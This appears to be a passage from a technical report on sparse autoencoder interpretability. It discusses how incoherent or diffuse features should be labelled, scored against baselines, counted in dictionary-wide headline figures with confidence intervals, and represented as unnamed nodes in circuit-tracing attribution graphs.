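An expert's verdict on a feature can change after a closer look. For one feature, the explainers suggested "missing". An expert searched the examples for that word, found few matches and rejected the explainers' labels. In the next stage, the same expert looked more closely, found the idea expressed in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well-explained. Without that closer look, the feature could have been classed as noisy.

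That expert had read the suggested labels before the examples and reversed two other verdicts in the same way. The other two experts read the examples first and didn't have this problem. Reading the examples first also seems wise with a diffuse feature because a suggested theme can make a few accidental matches look convincing.

The explainers' disagreement is weak evidence that no pattern exists. Three models may disagree because the examples are random, or because each has found a different part of a subtle pattern. There were also few clear cases to learn from. The reference set contains 11 features with missed context, and the experts each found only two or three by hand. All three experts found this stage the hardest.

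Testing a context rule on new documents, or running the sensitivity test described earlier, would give stronger evidence than the explainers' disagreement. One expert asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature fired, which would make these tests much easier.

If every rule fails, "no pattern found" is a better label than "noisy activation", which implies a cause that the evidence doesn't establish. Kim and colleagues class noisy activation as a failure of the SAE and recommend retraining, but their case study didn't retrain the SAE or measure the features' effects on the model's output. They also accept that polysemantic features, and features best described by their output, may need a category of their own. "No pattern found" covers those features as well as SAE failures.

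### Several scores and several labels

Different faults in a label need different tests. *FADE* (2025) uses four measures and reports that methods that rely on only one often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Clarity tests whether a language model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures how the feature reacts to text that fits the label, and purity measures how far its strong firings are limited to such text. Faithfulness compares the label with what the model containing the feature writes when a researcher amplifies or ablates that feature.

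For a diffuse feature, it helps to read the scores together. A label that describes one part of a mixture should have high clarity but low purity, because texts written from the label activate the feature, but many of the feature's other firings are unrelated to it. The label "code and punctuation" should have low clarity if the feature fires only in a few kinds of code. A label based on the feature's output may score poorly on the first three measures and still have high faithfulness.

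*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same measures. An evaluator model rates how well each text fits the label as 0, 1 or 2, and texts rated 1 are dropped before responsiveness and purity are calculated. A vague label will probably produce many 1s. If 60 of 100 texts are rated 1, the score depends on the other 40, so the number dropped should appear beside the score. Faithfulness uses the best result from several steering strengths, which gives a poor label several chances to score well, so a borrowed label should be scored on its best result from the same number of strengths.

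He et al. use the feature's activation to both train and test the explainer. The explainer receives the feature's decoder direction and writes several candidate labels. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training favours the highest-scoring candidate over a plausible one that scored clearly lower.

This improved the labels. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the new labels scored 46 out of 100 on whether texts written from a label trigger the feature, compared with 21 for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40 for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all the models and layers tested, the new labels scored between 27 and 58. A measure of how often dissimilar features get similar labels also fell, from 15.9% for the default labels to 3.7% for the new ones.

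For an incoherent feature, the benefit is less clear. The preference training leaves out features for which no candidate produces enough activation, which removes those that nobody can label. It also leaves out features for which all the candidates do about equally well, which probably removes many that fire on almost any text. The explainer is therefore not trained on cases where the right answer is to give no label. Using the highest activation also rewards a candidate for a single text that happens to activate the feature strongly, so a researcher who uses this test should report how many of the texts activated the feature.

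Some diffuse features may need more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions, scores how much they differ, and tests each against the feature's activations. For one unit in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. A single label would have to omit two of these or cover all three with a very general phrase.

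Very different descriptions of a feature could mean that it combines several patterns, but an explainer could also produce them from random examples. If the feature does combine several patterns, each description should predict firings on new text by itself, and together they should account for most of the firings. Three descriptions that each cover 30% of firings, with little overlap, would explain the feature fairly well, but three that each cover 4% would leave at least 88% unexplained, however well they fit their own examples.

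### A record for features 3248 and 3045

A one-line label is too short for most of this evidence, but a short record could give the feature's input description, output effect, score against a baseline, stability, tests tried and status. The proposed record below is filled in from Mendoza-Smith's appendix.

| Field | Feature 3248 | Feature 3045 |
|---|---|---|
| Input description | none; targets include d, newline, int, lib and "F" (6.62 bits) | none confirmed; targets are mostly punctuation and digits (5.98 bits); untested guess: code-like text |
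| Output effect | not tested | not tested |
| Score against a baseline | no label to score | not tested |
| Stability | other seeds not tested; firing-rate ratio between halves 0.995 | other seeds not tested; firing-rate ratio between halves 0.970 |
| Tests tried | entropy of targets, preceding tokens and positions; joint activity of the 30 coordinates; overlap with ordinary SAEs (best 0.091) | the same tests (best overlap 0.089) |
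| Status | no pattern found by these tests | label withheld until someone tests the guess |

Most of what a reader would want to know is untested. A reader who sees only the word "incoherent" can't tell this, and could easily think that someone had looked hard and found noise. The record includes the firing-rate ratios only because there is no better published evidence on stability.

A reasonable rule is to withhold a label unless it beats the borrowed labels on two tests. It should better predict when the feature fires on new documents, including similar texts where the feature doesn't fire, and texts written from it should trigger the feature more often. If it fails either test, the report should leave the input description empty and record the proposed label as a guess. The report can still describe the feature's output in a separate field if that description beats the controls for steering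 or ablation.

The rule will sometimes exclude a correct label. A tentative label such as "code-like text" is more useful than a blank because it gives the next researcher something to test. Readers may also take "no pattern found" to mean that the feature is meaningless and drop it from their analysis.

But tentative labels tend to lose their caveats once they are in a database. He et al. used Neuronpedia's default labels as the correct answers in the first stage of training their explainer, though later stages improved on them. A researcher who searches a dictionary for code features would find feature 3045 under "code-like text" and might never see that nobody had tested the label. Recording the guess outside the searchable label preserves most of its value with less risk.

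For feature 3045, comparing code with prose could confirm or rule out the guess fairly quickly, and if the guess holds up, it can become the label. Feature 3248 has no such guess. A label such as "mixed code and text fragments" would fit its five published targets, but it would also fit many other features, so "no pattern found by these tests" is the better entry for now.

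## Reporting incoherent features across a whole dictionary

A paper about a whole dictionary usually gives one headline number, the share of interpretable features. That share depends on which features the researchers counted.

In a hypothetical study, an SAE has 16,384 features. Of these, 13,000 fire often enough to count as alive, and the rest are dead. A researcher draws 600 live features at random, sets aside 24 that have too few examples to score, and finds a working label for 432 of the remaining 576.

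| Denominator | Features with a working label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored features | 432 of 576 | 75% |
| Sampled features | 432 of 600 | 72% |
| Live features | about 9,360 of 13,000 | 72% |
| All features | about 9,360 of 16,384 | 57% |

The 57% figure suits someone asking how much of the dictionary's capacity is useful. Someone reading a model's activations will never see the dead features, so 72% is more relevant to them. The 75% figure leaves out the 24 unscored features. Depending on how many of those have working labels, the share for the full sample is between 72% and 76%.

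Dead features can make a much bigger difference. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. If 70% of the live features had good labels, the well-labeled features would make up 25% of the dictionary.

None of these figures gives the share of incoherent features, since a label can also fail because the explainer was poor.

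### What the SAEBench protocol leaves out

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a label-scoring protocol that several later papers follow. They sample 1,000 features that are not dead and collect examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile. A language model writes a label for each feature, then uses the label to predict which of 14 passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, two contain the feature's strongest firings, and two are sampled with more weight on stronger firings. The score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct.

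Papers then publish an average. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, evaluates 1,000 features per SAE and reports the mean score of a random 100. The mean doesn't show what share of features are interpretable, and its baseline is high. If a feature is so rare that none of the ten random passages activates it, a scorer that always predicts "none" gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%.

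The protocol can also drop features before scoring them. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which uses a similar procedure, removes features estimated to fire fewer than 15 times in 5 million tokens. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) discards a feature if no firings remain after the strongest are masked, because the test also needs weaker examples.

It's hard to find out how many features these rules remove. In describing the protocol, Karvonen and colleagues give the sample size but not the number of rejected candidates. Bolik and colleagues say only that they collected more than 100 candidates per group to end up with 100.

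*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how many features the *DLM-Scope* filter would remove. It measured firing rates in 610 SAEs over about 122,000 tokens, and almost every feature fired at least once. A feature below the *DLM-Scope* cut-off would have at least a 69% chance of never firing in a sample that size, so such features must be rare in these SAEs, and the filter would probably remove few of them. When features that fire less than once per 1,000 tokens are counted as dead, the average share of dead features ranges from 19% to 50%, depending on the family of SAEs. That cut-off is harsh for a wide dictionary. In an SAE with 65,536 features and 40 active per token, the average feature fires on only 0.06% of tokens, which is below the 0.1% cut-off.

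These filters mostly remove features that are too rare to judge. They would keep a feature like 3248 if it fires about as often as the typical novel feature in its dictionary, which would fire 19,200 times in 2 million tokens. Filters on the quality of the examples are more worrying. *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages its label scores over 100 features from a pool that has already passed filters on activation and number of contexts. The paper calls the features in this pool "interpretable features", and the averages apply only to them.

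*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, reports its exclusions. Of 150 sampled features, 141 passed a screen for how often they fire, and 61 of those met the weaker of two interpretability criteria. That is 43% of the screened features, or between 41% and 47% of the sample, depending on how many of the nine excluded features would have met the criterion. The sample came from the 20th to 60th percentiles of firing frequency, so these figures don't describe the whole dictionary.

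### Twenty-one features out of 25

In Mendoza-Smith's blinded judge test, 21 of 25 features from the SAE with $d$ = 7 received a concept label. The Wilson interval is a good way to express the sampling error on a share from such a small sample. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ features, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

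with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here $\hat p$ is 0.84, the centre of the interval is 0.795 and the margin is 0.141, so the interval runs from about 65% to 94%. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, that means anywhere from about 260 to 1,420 features without a label.

The ordinary SAE's score of 25 out of 25 has an interval of 87% to 100%. The simpler textbook formula would give it no margin of error. If both SAEs had the same underlying share, a gap of four features or more would arise by chance about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the labelled shares alone don't show that the SAE with $d$ = 7 is worse. The average coherence ratings are better evidence of that.

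Reducing the margin to three percentage points would take a sample of about 570 features. The interval is approximate because the formula assumes a simple random sample, whereas Mendoza-Smith balanced rare and common features. It also covers only sampling error. If the judges gave labels to features that have no pattern, a larger sample would not correct that mistake.

### Features that carry more of the activation

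Counting features gives one that fires constantly the same weight as one that fires once a day. Zhang and Wang instead measure dominance, the share of all feature activation on an input that comes from one feature:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over all inputs, including those where it doesn't fire.

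The ten most frequently firing features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input in the median SAE, even though the dictionaries had thousands of features. In some SAEs, they accounted for over 30%. A random sample of 100 features from a dictionary of 4,096 would miss all ten about 78% of the time.

Zhang and Wang developed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) to test whether dominant features are as interpretable as the rest. It ranks an SAE's features by mean dominance, splits them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. A language model writes a short label from a feature's 20 strongest examples. Using only that label, the model then ranks three new examples, with high, medium and low activation, by how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of 20 such questions in which the model ranks all three examples correctly. Random guessing would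 score 17%.

The benchmark covers seven SAE architectures and models including GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It combines public SAEs with 162 that Zhang and Wang trained. They report sampling more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Sampling 80 features from each SAE would give at least 48,000, so either many SAEs yielded fewer than 80 or the test didn't cover all of them.

The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the others. This quarter scored lower in about 65% of SAEs. The gap persisted when the researchers matched features by firing frequency, and in a smaller check with different explainers and judges. It was largest in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap, which Zhang and Wang attribute to training settings that left too many features active. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the closest match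 to Mendoza-Smith's set-up, the most dominant quarter scored 58.4% and the others about 66.4%.

The paper describes dominant features as "systematically less interpretable". That's fair on average, but the difference is small (2.3 percentage points), and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. A low score doesn't prove that a feature mixes several concepts, because DAME would probably give low scores to dense features with a single function too.

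DAME also excludes rare features, testing only those that fire in at least 80 sequences. With the typical settings that Zhang and Wang describe, the search covers 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a feature has to fire in at least 5% of them. If firings are independent, it has to fire on at least about 0.3% of tokens. The least dominant quarter in the results is therefore a quarter of only the fairly common features.

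Dominance also depends on how features are scaled. Doubling a feature's activation and halving the length of its decoder direction raises its dominance but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The measure is therefore fair only if all decoder directions have the same length or each activation is first multiplied by the length of its direction. Even then, dominance describes the SAE's reconstruction, and a large component of the reconstruction may have little effect on the model's output.

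### Two headlines for one dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 features, and 205 of them (5%) have no working label but account for 30% of the total activation. A report could correctly state either that 95% of features have labels or that labelled features account for 70% of the activation. The two percentages differ because the average unlabelled feature has about eight times as much activation as the average labelled one.

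A second dictionary might have the reverse figures, with 30% of its features unlabelled but carrying only 5% of the activation. The first dictionary has a smaller share of unlabelled features, but someone using it to interpret a passage would run into unlabelled activity far more often.

An average of 30% also doesn't show how much the share varies between tokens. Unlabelled features might carry about 30% of the activation on every token, or nearly all of it on some tokens and very little on others. In the second case, a researcher could interpret most tokens well but would need to know which ones to avoid. Reporting the median and 90th percentile across tokens would distinguish the two cases.

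### Unlabelled features in a circuit

The share of activation becomes a practical problem when a researcher tries to trace how a model produced a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs compute. It then draws an attribution graph, whose nodes include active features and whose edges represent the effect of one node on another.

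Features don't need labels to appear in such a graph. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of every feature with non-zero activation, every input token and every error node (which represents what the transcoder failed to capture). People annotate the graph afterwards in a browser interface hosted by Neuronpedia. An unlabelled feature therefore starts with a node and disappears only if someone leaves it out when simplifying the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

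Suppose an output token's score receives +1.2 from labeled feature A, +0.6 from labeled feature B, +2.0 from unlabeled feature U1 and −0.8 from unlabeled feature U2, for a total of 3.0. Three quarters of U1's activation comes from A.

| Treatment of U1 and U2 | Effects in the graph | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | A +1.2, B +0.6 | 1.2 of the 3.0, and A's path through U1 |
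| Group them | A +1.2, B +0.6, unlabelled group +1.2 | that U1 and U2 have opposite effects |
| Keep them as unnamed nodes | A +1.2, B +0.6, U1 +2.0, U2 −0.8 | what U1 and U2 represent |

Dropping the two features distorts the graph most. A contributes 1.2 directly and 1.5 through U1, but the simplified graph shows less than half of that 2.7 total. Ignoring signs, the unlabelled features supply 2.8 of the 4.6 units of direct effect, or 61%, yet the graph looks 60% complete because the labelled features supply 1.8 of the net 3.0.

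Grouping keeps the total right and makes a large graph easier to read, but effects inside a group can cancel. If U2's effect were −2.0, the group's net effect would be zero and the group would seem irrelevant. The graph should therefore show each group's number of features and sum of absolute effects, as well as its net effect. Unlabelled features should also stay separate from the error nodes, because a transcoder can capture something that nobody has managed to describe.

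The best default is to keep each unlabelled feature that has a substantial effect as an unnamed node, with its identification number and measured effect, and to group those with small effects. *circuit-tracer* can set a feature to any value, so a researcher can check an important unnamed node by setting it to zero.

Sometimes features can be grouped because their effects are similar. Zhang and Wang describe two features in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only seven in common, but adding either one's decoder direction raised the score of the token "aim" by a similar amount, and their overall effects on the output were nearly parallel (cosine 0.943). If neither had a label, the pair could accurately be described as "two features with similar effects". Showing them separately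 would make their joint effect look smaller than it is.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Bolik and colleagues added one adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and found that about half of the features active on the noun in deeper layers switched off. The features that switched off had slightly lower label scores on average than those that stayed on, but the difference was well within the spread of scores. An unnamed node that matters in one graph may be missing from the graph of a slightly different prompt, so its effect is worth measuring on several versions of the prompt.

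### Is it worth publishing every incoherent feature?

The main argument for publishing all the incoherent features is that a later researcher may find a pattern the first one missed, as when one DECODE expert found a pattern on a second look. A full list would also let readers recalculate the headline share with their own denominator and test new labelling methods on hard cases.

Collecting the automatic evidence takes little time or money. Karvonen and colleagues' label test takes about nine minutes per SAE on one graphics card. Zhang and Wang put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features with Paulo and colleagues' system at about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature.

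Human time is the main limit on how many features can be studied. The first DECODE expert's results put 7,123 features in the "noisy" category. Spending ten minutes reading each feature's examples would take nearly 1,200 hours, not including ablations or retraining. Even then, a careful study of a feature that other seeds don't reproduce might tell us about one training run and very little about the language model.

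SAEs may also not be useful enough to warrant this much work. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, in the post *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. Zhang and Wang cite the post among several studies in which SAE features did worse than supervised methods on tasks with known answers. If a simpler method detects a concept better, cataloguing every feature that nobody can label is hard to justify as a priority.

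The decision is stronger evidence against exhaustive diagnosis than against reporting. It concerns where a team should spend its research time, and a team that has already trained and scored an SAE can publish the SAE's failures with little extra work. Zhang and Wang also cite a reply by Peng and colleagues, who argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting ones that researchers specify in advance. The unlabelled features matter more for discovery, since an unknown concept might well be among them.

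A sensible compromise is to publish the automatic evidence for every feature and manually examine only those that carry a lot of activation or have a large effect on the output. In the dictionary where 5% of features carried 30% of the activation, that would mean examining at most 205 features, or about 34 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

### The minimum a report should state

Readers need a baseline to interpret a label score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. In the activating examples, the target token was always in the centre. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on reconstructed versions of the tests, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

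The table fills in a minimum report for the invented study of 16,384 features.

| Figure to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Total features, live features and the rule for "alive" | 16,384 and 13,000; at least 15 firings in 2 million tokens |
| Sample size and method | 600 live features, drawn at random |
| Exclusions, with reasons | 24 with too few examples to score |
| Features with a working label, with a 95% interval | 432 of 600, or 72% (68–75%) |
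| Baseline on the same test | 48 of 600 pass with a label borrowed from another feature |
| Share of activation from features without a working label | 41% on average, 70% at the 90th percentile of tokens |
| Features searched further, and the result | 30 of the 144 failures; no pattern found for 19, with a list of the tests |

The last row counts the 144 features whose labels failed separately from the 19 that are incoherent under the listed tests. A report that uses the features in a circuit should also give the share of the direct effect, ignoring signs, that passes through unnamed nodes.
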